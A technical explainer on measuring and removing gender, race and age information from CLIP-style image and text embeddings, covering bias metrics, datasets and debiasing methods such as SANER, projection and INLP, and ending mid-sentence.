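# Removing demographic attributes from vision-language embeddings and auditing what else disappears

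## How image and text embeddings carry demographic information, and how bias in them is measured

A vision-language embedding is a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers, that a model assigns to an image or a text. The model assigns nearby vectors to matching images and texts, so the vector for a photograph of a dog on a beach is close to the one for "a dog on a beach" and far from the one for "a parked car". CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known of these models, and most research on bias in these embeddings uses CLIP or a related open-source model.

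The vectors also carry information about the perceived gender, race, skin tone and age of the people in the pictures. As a result, a search for "a doctor" may return mostly men. We say "perceived" because most datasets record these demographic attributes as annotators see them, not as people identify themselves. Researchers have tried to remove these attributes from the vectors. Anyone who does this, or judges whether it worked, needs to know how the attributes got in and how bias and usefulness are usually measured.

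### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together, from scratch, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training runs in batches of N pairs (N was 32,768). Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a linear map carries that vector into a space common to both, and the program rescales it to length 1. The similarity of an image vector u and a text vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

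$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A batch yields a grid of N × N cosines, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to false ones. The loss for image i is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\,s\cos(u_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\cos(u_i,v_j)}}$$

where s is a scale factor that training also adjusts, with a cap at 100. This is the loss of a multiple-choice question with N captions to choose from. CLIP's full loss averages it with the reverse question, which of the N images belongs to a given caption. Training raises the cosines of true pairs and lowers the others.

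With a scale factor of s = 100, an image whose cosine is 0.25 with one label and 0.23 with another gets a probability of 88% for the first and 12% for the second. Because differences in the second decimal matter this much, a small gender component in a vector can be enough to change which label the image gets.

Users can apply the vectors to new tasks without retraining the model. In zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples, a user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and assigns each image to the description with which it has the highest cosine similarity. Text-to-image retrieval ranks the images in a collection by their cosine similarity to a text query and shows the top results. The query can be neutral, meaning that it names no demographic group ("a doctor"), or explicit ("a female doctor").

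Image generators such as Stable Diffusion take the text embedding as input. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), changing the prompt's embedding while holding the random seed fixed altered the balance of men and women in generated pictures of doctors and firefighters. CLIP encoders are also used in chat systems that accept pictures, but their bias may affect the output less there. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that when developers adapt different CLIPs to a frozen language model, the resulting representations converge, which weakens any effect of each CLIP's original bias.

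### How gender and race get into the vectors

Encoding gender helps a model match captions to images, even though nothing in the loss is specific to people. If one caption in a batch mentions a woman on a bicycle and several pictures show cyclists, vectors that encode gender make the right match easier. The vectors come to encode race and age in the same way whenever captions mention them or things correlated with them.

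The second route is unequal co-occurrence. OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, so auditors use LAION-400M, a public web collection of similar size on which several open-source CLIP models were trained. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a person detector over the whole collection and labelled almost 200 million people with classifiers for perceived gender and race. About 42% of the detected people were labelled men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Among images whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People perceived as White or East Asian appeared 22% less often.

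Gender imbalance in the training data correlates closely with gender bias in CLIP's text embeddings. For 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues computed the share of women among captioned images that showed only one gender. They then took a CLIP model trained on the same collection and measured how much closer each category's text embedding lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit from the first measure to the second explained 57% to 71% of the variance, depending on which pictures represented the two genders. The study does not establish causation, since nobody retrained CLIP on altered data, and the results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not White. The embedding of "sailor" can lie closer to pictures of men even when the prompt contains no gendered word, which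 makes it hard to treat gender as a separate attribute that can be removed.

The choice of labeller affects the measured size of an imbalance more than its direction. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, and labelled them with two classifiers. One classifier put the share of men at 57 to 61%, and the other put it above 70%. Both found a White share of 50 to 60%, and both linked angry faces with men and happy faces with women.

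### What the early tests found

The paper that introduced CLIP included tests for bias. The results are for models from 2021 and are now of historical interest, but they shaped what later work tried to fix.

Radford and colleagues tested how well CLIP recognised gender across racial groups. Zero-shot accuracy varied little, from 95.3% for White women to 98.3% for Indian women and Middle Eastern men. They also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, which averaged about 97.5%. A classifier used this way, to test whether embeddings contain a piece of information, is called a probe. Zero-shot accuracy on race was less even, at 58.3% for White faces and 91.3% for all others, while a probe reached about 93% for both. The embeddings therefore contained gender and race information that a linear classifier could recover.

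A second test, for denigrating labels, had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs using fourteen combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of all images and to about 14% of the images of Black people, but to less than 8% of the images of every other group. It assigned crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. By race, the crime rates were highest for White (24.9%) and Indian (24.4%) faces, compared with 16.4% for Black faces and 1.3% for East Asian faces, a pattern that doesn't match the stereotype linking Black people with crime.

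These rates depend heavily on the list of labels. Adding "child" to the list reduced the share of three- to nine-year-olds given a crime or non-human label from 35.0% to 4.3%, even though the embeddings had not changed.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) extended the test with 597 standardised portraits and eight labels, seven of them offensive and the other "human being". OpenAI's largest standard CLIP chose "human being" for 13.4% of the portraits. An open-source model of the same architecture chose it for 18.6% after training on 400 million pairs and for 9.4% after training on two billion. Most of the labels were offensive, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The comparison between the two open-source models is more informative because both were given the same portraits and labels. The one trained on more data did worse.

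*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues at Meta, 2024) measured how often models assign harmful labels to people with different skin tones. It used frames from Casual Conversations, a set of videos in which consenting participants state their own age and gender. The models classified each face using the 1,000 everyday labels of the ImageNet benchmark plus "people" and "face". Twenty labels counted as harmful (eighteen primates, "pig" and "cockroach"), and a prediction counted as harmful if most of its top five labels were among them. Averaged over the models, predictions were harmful for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin tone and 21.6% of those with lighter skin, a ratio of about 3.4. BLIP-2, a newer model with better scores on standard vision tasks, had lower rates (44.5% and 6.7%) but a higher ratio of 6.6.

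ImageNet has almost no labels for people, which must inflate these rates for everybody, but it does not easily explain the gap, since every face was classified using the same list of labels. Gender differences were less consistent across models. One CLIP model produced harmful labels for 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men, while BLIP-2 did so for 33.6% of the women and 45.7% of the men. A correction fitted to one model's bias could therefore worsen the bias in another.

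### The datasets that recur

Five collections supply most of the numbers in this field.

- FairFace contains 108,501 face images with labels for two genders, seven racial groups and nine age bands, and its designers aimed for a balance across them.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels for features such as hair colour and glasses; lighter skin tones dominate.
- FACET, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, shows people in whole scenes instead of cropped faces, with labels for occupation and perceived gender and skin tone.
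- Flickr30K pairs about 31,000 everyday photographs with captions that people wrote for them, and researchers usually test on 1,000 of these photographs.
- COCO is a larger collection of the same kind, with roughly 100,000 training photographs.

The first three serve mainly to measure bias and the last two to measure whether search still works.

### Measures of usefulness and bias

**Recall@K** is the share of queries whose correct image appears among the first K results. For a set Q of captions, each with one matching photograph,

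$$\text{Recall@}K=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\{\text{rank of the correct image for }q\le K\}$$

where the symbol **1** stands for one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. On the 1,000 test photographs of Flickr30K, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, measured a Recall@5 of 86.1% for a mid-sized CLIP model. Guessing would give 0.5%.

**MaxSkew** measures whether a search over-represents some group. It comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised it for LinkedIn's candidate search, and Berg and colleagues carried it over to image retrieval. Let $p_a$ be the share of group a among the top k results and $d_a$ the share that the group ought to have. Then

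$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_a\ \ln\frac{p_a}{d_a}$$

Suppose the neutral query "a photo of a smart person" returns 600 men and 400 women in its top 1,000 results. If the reference is an equal split, the skew is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for men and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.18. If the collection is 60% men and the researcher uses that as the reference, the skew is ln(0.6/0.6) = 0, and the same results count as unbiased. A search that ignored gender entirely would still score about 0.18 on this collection if the reference were an equal split.

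Published papers use both references. The worked example in Geyik and colleagues uses the shares in the pool of qualified candidates, 40% men and 60% women, though their definition leaves the choice open. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* and *They're All Doctors* (2024) divide by an equal share for every group. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, calls the measure strongly normative because someone has to decide what the right share is before computing it. The choice hardly matters for gender on FairFace, which has nearly equal numbers of men and women, but it can determine the result on a collection of photographs of nurses or mechanics.

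Smaller differences in convention also make results harder to compare. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) takes the largest absolute value of the logarithm, which changes the example's 0.18 to 0.22. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) multiplies its values by 100.

Berg and colleagues found gender scores of 0.185 to 0.233 for four of OpenAI's CLIP models on FairFace, meaning that roughly 60 to 63% of the top 1,000 results came from one gender. Scores for gender and race aren't directly comparable, because the largest possible value is ln 2 = 0.69 for two groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven.

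**The demographic parity gap** applies to classification. It is the largest difference between groups in the rate of a given prediction:

$$\max_{i,j}\left|P(\hat y=1\mid z=i)-P(\hat y=1\mid z=j)\right|$$

Here ŷ is the prediction and z is the group. In the 2021 test, the gap between men and women for crime labels was 16.5 − 9.8 = 6.7 percentage points.

**The equal-opportunity gap** makes the same comparison among only those people for whom the label is true (y = 1), so it compares true-positive rates:

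$$\max_{i,j}\left|P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,z=i)-P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,z=j)\right|$$

If a classifier detects glasses on 90% of the women who wear them and 80% of the men who do, its equal-opportunity gap is 10 points. Ali and colleagues recommend this measure where people would agree on the correct label, as with glasses, and demographic parity where they would disagree, as with "criminal" against "innocent person". The two measures can give different results. In CelebA, blond men are rare and blond women are more common, so a perfect classifier of hair colour would have an equal-opportunity gap of zero but a large demographic parity gap.

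**Worst-group accuracy** splits the test images by class and demographic group together and reports the lowest accuracy of any cell:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{x\in g}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}$$

where f(x) is the predicted class, y the true one and $n_g$ the number of images in cell g. The standard test asks for blond or non-blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the misleading cue, which gives four cells. Blond men usually come last. For one large CLIP model, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* reports an average accuracy of 87.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%.

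**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, judges a score without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12P(s^+=s^-)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Higher is better for a task that users care about, but a probe that tries to recover gender after it has been removed ideally scores 0.5.

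These measures may not capture the harm that people suffer, and two large surveys of CLIP-type models suggest that they need not agree with one another. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 models for associations between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant concepts, again using cosine similarity. The choice of training data predicted bias better than architecture did, and models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality tended to show stronger bias.

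*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured worst-group accuracy in 194 models. Models trained on a dataset filtered by a neural network had the highest average on CelebA, at 86.2%. Increasing model size did not reliably help, since the larger model did worse on CelebA in 16 of the 26 comparisons where only size varied. This kind of filtering can therefore appear to reduce bias when measured by worst-group accuracy but to cause it when measured by the association tests.

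## Deciding what should be removed and what should be kept

Someone who searches for "a doctor" has asked only for a profession, so if the results show mostly men, something other than the request has shaped them. Someone who searches for "a female doctor" has also specified gender. Subtracting gender from every text embedding may improve the results for "a doctor", but it makes the results for "a female doctor" wrong because it removes part of what the user asked for.

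Whoever edits the embeddings has to decide beforehand which queries the edit should affect, which groups to name, what mix of people to target, and whether to change text vectors, image vectors or both. These choices constrain one another. For example, once an edit removes gender from the image vectors, no wording of the query can bring it back.

### Training an edit to leave explicit texts alone

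*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder. The network corrects the vectors of neutral texts and leaves explicit ones nearly unchanged. For gender, training on the caption "A woman is eating salad" goes as follows.

1. A program replaces gendered words, using a fixed list, to get "A person is eating salad".
2. It also writes one explicit version per group, "A woman is eating salad" and "A man is eating salad".
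3. CLIP turns the neutral caption into a vector z and the explicit ones into vectors $v_g$, one for each group g. The network adds a correction r(z) to the neutral vector.
4. Training adjusts the network until the corrected vector is about equally similar to every explicit version.

The debiasing loss is the spread, across groups, of the similarities

$$s_g=\cos\big(z+r(z),\,v_g\big)$$

and it is zero when they are all equal. On its own this loss would distort the embeddings, so Hirota and colleagues added two more. A reconstruction loss penalises any change to the vector of the original caption, which still contains "woman". A contrastive loss, the kind CLIP itself trains on, keeps captions close to their images. The total is

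$$L=L_{\text{debias}}+0.1\,L_{\text{reconstruct}}+0.0001\,L_{\text{contrast}}$$

The selectivity comes mainly from the reconstruction loss. At search time the network runs on every text without a check for whether it is explicit, but it has learned to change explicit texts very little. The people in the training images don't need to be labeled, because the groups come from the words. Training took five hours on one GPU with about 170,000 COCO captions.

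On FairFace, with an equal split as the reference, MaxSkew for occupation queries fell from 0.337 to 0.145 for gender and from 0.574 to 0.457 for race. It barely changed for age, from 1.211 to 1.126. Plain projection raised MaxSkew on the same queries to 0.374 for gender and 0.753 for race.

### Deciding at search time

In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the decision about what to remove and what to keep until the search is run. Their program briefly retrains the text encoder for each query and then resets it.

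1. CLIP finds the image y* that best matches the query q.
2. The program compares this match with the average similarity between y* and a set A of plain group descriptions, such as "a photo of a male person". The gate switches on if

$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02$$

where S is cosine similarity. A small difference means that a generic description of a person fits the image almost as well as the query does.

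3. If the gate is off, the program takes the top 10 images and adjusts the encoder in three small steps, rewarding images that match the query well according to a larger CLIP model. If the gate is on, it takes 1,024 images and ten steps, and it also penalises images from over-represented groups.

The penalty for image k is

$$d_k=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c^{(k)}\left(p_c-\frac1C\right)$$

Here $\alpha_c^{(k)}$ is the estimated probability that the image shows group c, $p_c$ is its average over all candidates, and C is the number of groups. If 70% of the candidates are men, an image that clearly shows a man gets a penalty of 0.2 and one that clearly shows a woman gets a bonus of 0.2.

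In an ablation for age on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the gate kept the penalty from lowering accuracy on ImageNet. Without the penalty, MaxSkew was 0.604 and accuracy 70.4%. Applying the penalty to every query cut MaxSkew to 0.149 but also cut accuracy to 54.0%. With the gate, MaxSkew was 0.151 and accuracy 70.4%. Unedited CLIP reaches 68.3%, and most of the gain over it comes from the larger model that supplies the reward. In the gender experiments, a reward model of the same size as the edited one gave only 68.7%.

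The reduction in skew did not always carry over to other images. When the group labels came from UTKFace, gender skew on FACET fell from 0.478 to 0.053, but age skew stayed at 0.74. Han and colleagues suggest that age cues depend on fine facial detail, which whole-scene photographs often lack.

The gate separates queries about people from queries about objects, but it doesn't separate neutral queries from explicit ones that name an attribute such as gender. It switched on for 99.9% of UTKFace queries and 0.1% of ImageNet queries, and it also switches on for "a photo of a male doctor". For explicit queries on FACET, Han and colleagues found that the share of the top 10 results showing the requested gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, when they removed the reward for matching the query and kept only the penalty. Explicit queries still work because the matching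 reward offsets the penalty, so a stronger penalty could plausibly damage them.

The method is also slow, taking 467 milliseconds for a gated query compared with 4.5 for unedited CLIP. Its threshold needs resetting for each model. On BLIP, another vision-language model, the threshold of 0.02 switched the gate on for only 86% of UTKFace queries and 8% of ImageNet queries.

For image generators, *EquiSteer* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether the prompt explicitly names a group. The gate runs once, at the first step of generation, and computes a score from the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. The score is higher when the prompt names a group. If it is above a threshold set halfway between the average scores for explicit and neutral prompts, the gate leaves the prompt alone.

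### What uniform removal does to image generation

The loss of gender is easy to see in generated pictures. Hirota and colleagues replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with edited versions and had people label the gender in the pictures. Every picture matched the gender in the prompt with both the original encoder and the SANER version. After plain projection, only 58% matched for prompts that specified a woman and 79% for prompts that specified a man.

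Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the same generator in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models*. Their edit removes only part of the gender component and treats neutral and explicit prompts alike. They compared it with plain and calibrated projection, both from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, and with SFID, which replaces the coordinates that best predict the attribute with neutral values.

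| Edit to the text encoder | Requested gender shown (explicit prompts) | Average share of the more common gender (neutral prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 84% |
| Plain projection | 53.4% | 78% |
| Calibrated projection | 56.6% | 79% |
| SFID | 67.2% | 79% |
| Lian and colleagues | 74.6% | 78% |

The last column converts their fairness score, which for two groups is √2 times the distance between a group's share and one half. All four edits reduced the imbalance by about the same amount, so they differ mainly in how much they damaged results for explicit prompts.

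Lian and colleagues wrote 34 explicit prompts, one per occupation, and picked the five whose pictures from the unedited generator matched the text worst by CLIP's own score. The 75.4% is therefore a result for hard prompts, not for explicit prompts in general. Three annotators checked 100 pictures per prompt for errors, or 500 per method. If they disagreed or were unsure about a picture, the researchers generated a new one until all three agreed.

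Each prompt also named the gender that the unedited generator already favoured for that occupation, such as "a male dentist". Lian and colleagues chose these prompts because many edits overcorrect and then fail to generate the formerly dominant group. But the test leaves out prompts like "a female doctor", which motivate selective editing. Hirota and colleagues report results for both kinds of prompt, and performance fell more on requests for women.

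Gender accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage. The edit by Lian and colleagues lowered the average CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 32.8 to 24.2 on explicit prompts, even though pictures that had shown the requested gender before the edit almost always still did. SANER lowered a similar score on ordinary COCO captions only from 31.2 to 31.0.

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a newer generator, Stable Diffusion XL, with prompts such as "a photo of a man who works as a nurse". The prompts covered 83 occupations, and they generated ten pictures for each prompt. BLIP-2 classified the person in each picture as male or female. The unedited generator produced the wrong gender in 2.35% of pictures. SFID reduced this to 0.84%, and their own projection method reduced it to 0.78%.

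DeAR, which was built for image embeddings, trains a network to subtract whatever reveals the attribute from an embedding. Its error rate was 44.6%. The rates for male and female prompts differed by 89 percentage points, twice the overall rate, so the generator must have got one gender wrong about 89% of the time and the other almost never. It drew nearly everyone as the same gender, whatever the prompt. The neutral prompts confirm this, since 99.9% of those pictures showed the more common gender for the occupation. DeAR did no such harm on another generator, CoDi, where the error rate was 5.4%, compared with 5.5% for unedited embeddings.

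The unedited error rates of 24.6% and 2.35% are not a fair comparison of the generators, because the two studies also used different prompts and judges, and only Lian and colleagues selected the prompts with the worst scores. Even on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited accuracy was 75.4% for Lian and colleagues and 100% for Hirota and colleagues. Selecting hard prompts explains much of that difference but probably not all, because the average over all 34 prompts would have been only 96% even if the other 29 had produced no errors. Comparing methods within a study is safer, though the results can still conflict between studies. SFID made explicit prompts worse in one study and better in the other.

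The gains on neutral prompts are modest in all three studies. The average share of the more common gender fell from 86% to 78% under SANER, and from 83% to 79% under the projection method of Zhao and colleagues. With ten pictures per occupation, a perfectly balanced generator would average about 62% by chance, and both results are far above that.

One possible reason text edits don't achieve more is that the rest of the generator is also biased. *FAIRT2V* (2026), however, compared the gender leaning of CLIP's text vectors for 16 occupations with the people in generated videos, and identified the text input as the primary source of demographic bias. If the same held for image generators, text edits should achieve more, unless they leave much of the gender information in place. *LightFair* (2025), which edits the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, reports that the generator still draws clearly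 male or female people when the text vector leans neither way. The image-producing part then determines the gender, and it may not produce men and women equally often.

### An equal split or the make-up of the collection

These methods do not all aim for the same mix of people in the results. Han and colleagues use a penalty that pushes the results towards equal shares. SANER makes a weaker demand, that a gender-neutral query be equally similar to the male and female versions of the text, so the query would still return roughly the mix in the collection.

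The reference share in MaxSkew determines whether that counts as success. Hirota and colleagues use an equal split. Lian and colleagues use the collection's make-up for image search and an equal split for image generation, where there is no collection to match.

The argument for using the make-up of the collection as the target for search results is that it separates the skew the embeddings add from the imbalance already in the collection, and avoids forcing poor matches into the results. If a collection has 95 male mechanics and five female ones, a top 20 with equal numbers of men and women would need ten women, and at least five of them would not be mechanics.

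The argument for an equal split is that the collection itself may be biased, especially if it came from the web. Search results that matched its proportions would then pass the bias on to users and still get a perfect score. But an equal split is a strange target for some neutral queries, such as "a bearded person", and Han and colleagues themselves warn that it may not suit every task.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024) leaves the target open. For the set R of the top k results, it asks that

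$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in R}c(x)\approx\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c(X)]$$

where c(x) records membership of a group and Q is any reference population that the user chooses. An equal split is one choice of Q, the collection is another, and a national workforce could be a third. This doesn't settle which one is right, but it forces people to state their choice.

An edit to the embeddings can reorder pictures but cannot add any, so it seems fairer to judge it against the make-up of the collection than against equal representation. Getting equal representation from an unequal collection requires a step that counts how many results belong to each group, as Han and colleagues' penalty does.

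### Texts, images or both

Editing only the text vectors takes little computation. A search service that has stored vectors for millions of pictures can leave them unchanged and edit each query as it arrives. Other uses of the stored vectors are unaffected, and the edit is easy to undo. Generators like Stable Diffusion take only the text vector, so there is no image vector to edit. Most importantly, the service can remove gender from some queries and keep it in others. The image vectors keep their gender information, so a search for "a female doctor" can still find women.

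For a full projection, editing the texts also does most of what editing both would do. Let u be a text vector and v an image vector, and let P be the matrix that removes the attribute component. Because P is an orthogonal projection,

$$(Pu)\cdot(Pv)=(Pu)\cdot v$$

Once the text vector has no gender component, the image vector's gender component contributes nothing to their dot product. Removing it from the image vector too affects the cosine similarity only by changing that vector's length, which is in the denominator.

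Lian and colleagues measured the difference for their partial edit. On Flickr30K, MaxSkew was 0.203 without any edit, 0.134 with only the images edited, 0.133 with only the texts edited and 0.118 with both edited. On CelebA, the largest equal-opportunity gap among groups defined by gender and age was 45.0 points without any edit, and 41.7, 41.1 and 40.1 points with the same three edits. They conclude that both edits are necessary. Editing both did work best, but editing the texts alone achieved about four fifths of the improvement on each dataset.

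The case for editing image vectors is stronger when people use them without any text. For example, if a company trains a classifier on stored image vectors to sort job applicants' photographs, editing the text encoder has no effect on the classifier.

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, found that more of CLIP's bias came from the image side. They retrained the text encoder, the image encoder or both on examples that go against stereotypes, then tested how accurately CLIP identified the gender of people at work. In pictures of two people, accuracy for men and women differed by 30 points before retraining. The gap was 17 points after they retrained the text encoder, 8 after the image encoder and 7 after both. Another way of choosing the training examples worked much less well, leaving gaps of 27 points after they retrained the image encoder and 34 after both. In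 a different model, PaliGemma 2, more of the bias came from the text side.

This evidence supports working on the image encoder, but not removing gender from it. A model scores well on the test by recognising gender equally well in everyone, so a model with no gender information would fail.

### Which groups, and whose labels

An edit can only balance the groups that someone has named. SANER doesn't need labelled images, but it needs word lists, and choosing the words requires judgement. The gender list treats "pregnant" as a female word. The age list includes "girl" and "boy", which are also on the gender list. The edit uses only two age groups, young and old. The race list mixes "black" and "white" with nationalities such as "Italian" and "Canadian". A program that deleted every word on the race list would turn "a man in a white shirt" into "a man in a shirt".

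Evaluation labels have similar problems. For Flickr30K, Lian and colleagues took gender from caption words such as "man" and "lady". They kept only pictures of one person with a gendered caption, leaving 3,079 image-text pairs from a dataset of 31,783 images. For FACET, they left out people whom annotators had labelled non-binary or whose gender the annotators were unsure about. Replacing generated pictures until three annotators agree has the same effect, as does asking BLIP-2 to choose between male and female. All of these results describe people whose gender looked obvious to someone else, so they are weak evidence of how an edit treats other people.

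Naming each attribute separately can also hide problems. Search results may include equal numbers of men and women, and of people with light and dark skin, but hardly any women with dark skin. Lian and colleagues therefore test combinations such as gender with skin tone. Han and colleagues can balance combinations by treating each one as a separate group, but this weakens the effect on each attribute. On UTKFace, balancing gender alone reduced gender skew from 0.114 to 0.051, and balancing race alone reduced race skew from 0.575 to 0.150. Balancing the combinations reduced them only to 0.072 and 0.381. The number of groups also grows quickly, since two genders, four races and three age bands make 24 combinations.

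## Finding where the attribute sits in the embedding

After naming the groups, researchers still have to find which part of the embedding encodes them, because CLIP's embeddings have no entry labelled "gender". Some methods look for the attribute with a few written prompts, and others need thousands of labelled photographs. Both kinds assume something about how the model stores the attribute. If that assumption is wrong, the edit leaves part of the attribute in place or removes something else.

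The most common assumption is that an attribute such as gender is a direction in the embedding space, so that moving a vector along that direction makes it more male or more female, whatever else the vector represents.

### Directions from text prompts

Text prompts can locate the attribute without labelled images. For gender, one embeds "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" and subtracts one vector from the other. The subtraction cancels much of what the prompts share, including much of the "doctor" content that would remain if the two embeddings themselves were used as the attribute subspace. For n groups, subtracting the first group's vector from each of the others gives at most n − 1 directions.

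The wording affects the result because no single phrase stands for a whole group. "Man", "gentleman" and "boy" all refer to males but have different connotations. Lian and colleagues therefore have a language model insert the group into the prompt and then write m alternative phrasings, such as "a photo of a masculine doctor". They add up the embeddings and rescale the sum to length 1:

$$p_g=\frac{e_g+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e_g^{(i)}}{\left\|e_g+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e_g^{(i)}\right\|}$$

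Here $e_g$ is the embedding of the main phrasing for group g and $e_g^{(i)}$ that of alternative i.

Unedited CLIP had a MaxSkew of 0.203 on Flickr30K. The main phrasing alone reduced it to 0.134, the alternatives alone to 0.141, and all of them together to 0.118. The largest equal-opportunity gap on CelebA followed the same order, at 41.1, 41.8 and 40.1 points. Using more phrasings is therefore not always better, since an average of the alternatives did slightly worse than one natural phrase. Using another language model instead of GPT-5 to write the phrasings hardly changed the skew.

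Prompts give a direction in which text embeddings differ. Using that direction to edit search queries assumes that the embeddings of pictures of men and women differ in the same direction. If they don't, an edited query can be equally similar to "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" and still return mostly pictures of men.

### Average embeddings of labelled images

With labelled pictures one can measure the difference between the groups directly. Let $\mu_w$ and $\mu_m$ be the average image embeddings of women and men. For a query u, the average dot product with pictures of women minus the average with pictures of men is

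$$u\cdot\mu_w-u\cdot\mu_m=u\cdot(\mu_w-\mu_m)$$

This is zero exactly when u is at right angles to $\mu_w-\mu_m$. Removing the $\mu_w-\mu_m$ direction from the query therefore equalises the two averages, while removing a text-derived direction does so only if it lines up with $\mu_w-\mu_m$. The argument covers averages over all the pictures, but the top results for "a doctor" come from a small and unusual part of the collection, where men and women may differ in other ways.

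Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) compared directions derived from text and from images in *Wring Out the Bias*, which introduces WRING, an edit that rotates embeddings instead of projecting them. For text directions, they subtracted neutral prompts ("a photo of a person") from group prompts and averaged the differences. For image directions, they set aside 20% of each dataset and averaged the embeddings of each group's pictures.

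Gerych and colleagues found that directions from images removed more of the target bias than directions from text, both for projection and for WRING. This held on average over three CLIP models on FairFace, CelebA and a set of dog photographs labelled by breed and background. They show the difference only in charts, without giving its size.

The comparison favours images somewhat, because the reference pictures came from the same dataset as the test pictures, while the prompts were written independently of any dataset. CelebA has no race labels, so the labels came from CLIP's zero-shot classification. The image directions for race on CelebA therefore depend on how CLIP already classifies race.

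Lian and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic advantage for methods that use labels. They attribute this to several of these methods being trained on FairFace's cropped faces and then applied to whole scenes. Their classification results support this finding, but their retrieval results are less clear. On Flickr30K, the four methods that use labels had skews of 0.117 to 0.136, compared with 0.141 and 0.143 for two older prompt-based projections. Lian and colleagues' own prompt-based method, at 0.118, was within that range. The older projections edit only text embeddings, while the other five methods also edit image embeddings, so the labels may not explain the difference.

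The two studies are consistent if labelled pictures help mainly when they resemble the collection being edited. A photo archive with its own labelled sample should probably use it. An archive that would have to borrow labels from a face dataset may do as well with carefully averaged prompts.

### Directions learned by a classifier

Comparing the average embeddings of two groups gives only one direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) argued that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions, many of which nobody would think to name. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns these directions from labelled vectors.

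1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. The classifier is a list of weights w, which is itself a direction in the space.
2. Subtract from every vector x its component along w:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common group.

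With more than two groups, the classifier has one weight vector per group, and step 2 removes all of these directions from the embeddings. Each round finds directions orthogonal to the earlier ones, and the directions from all rounds span the attribute subspace.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. They took the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words, judged by the direction from "she" to "he", along with 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier initially distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy. Removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered its accuracy to 80.7%. Ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%, which is no better than chance.

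This shows that pairs of words chosen by hand miss much of what a classifier can use. It doesn't show that gender needs 35 directions. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Removing w leaves a difference of

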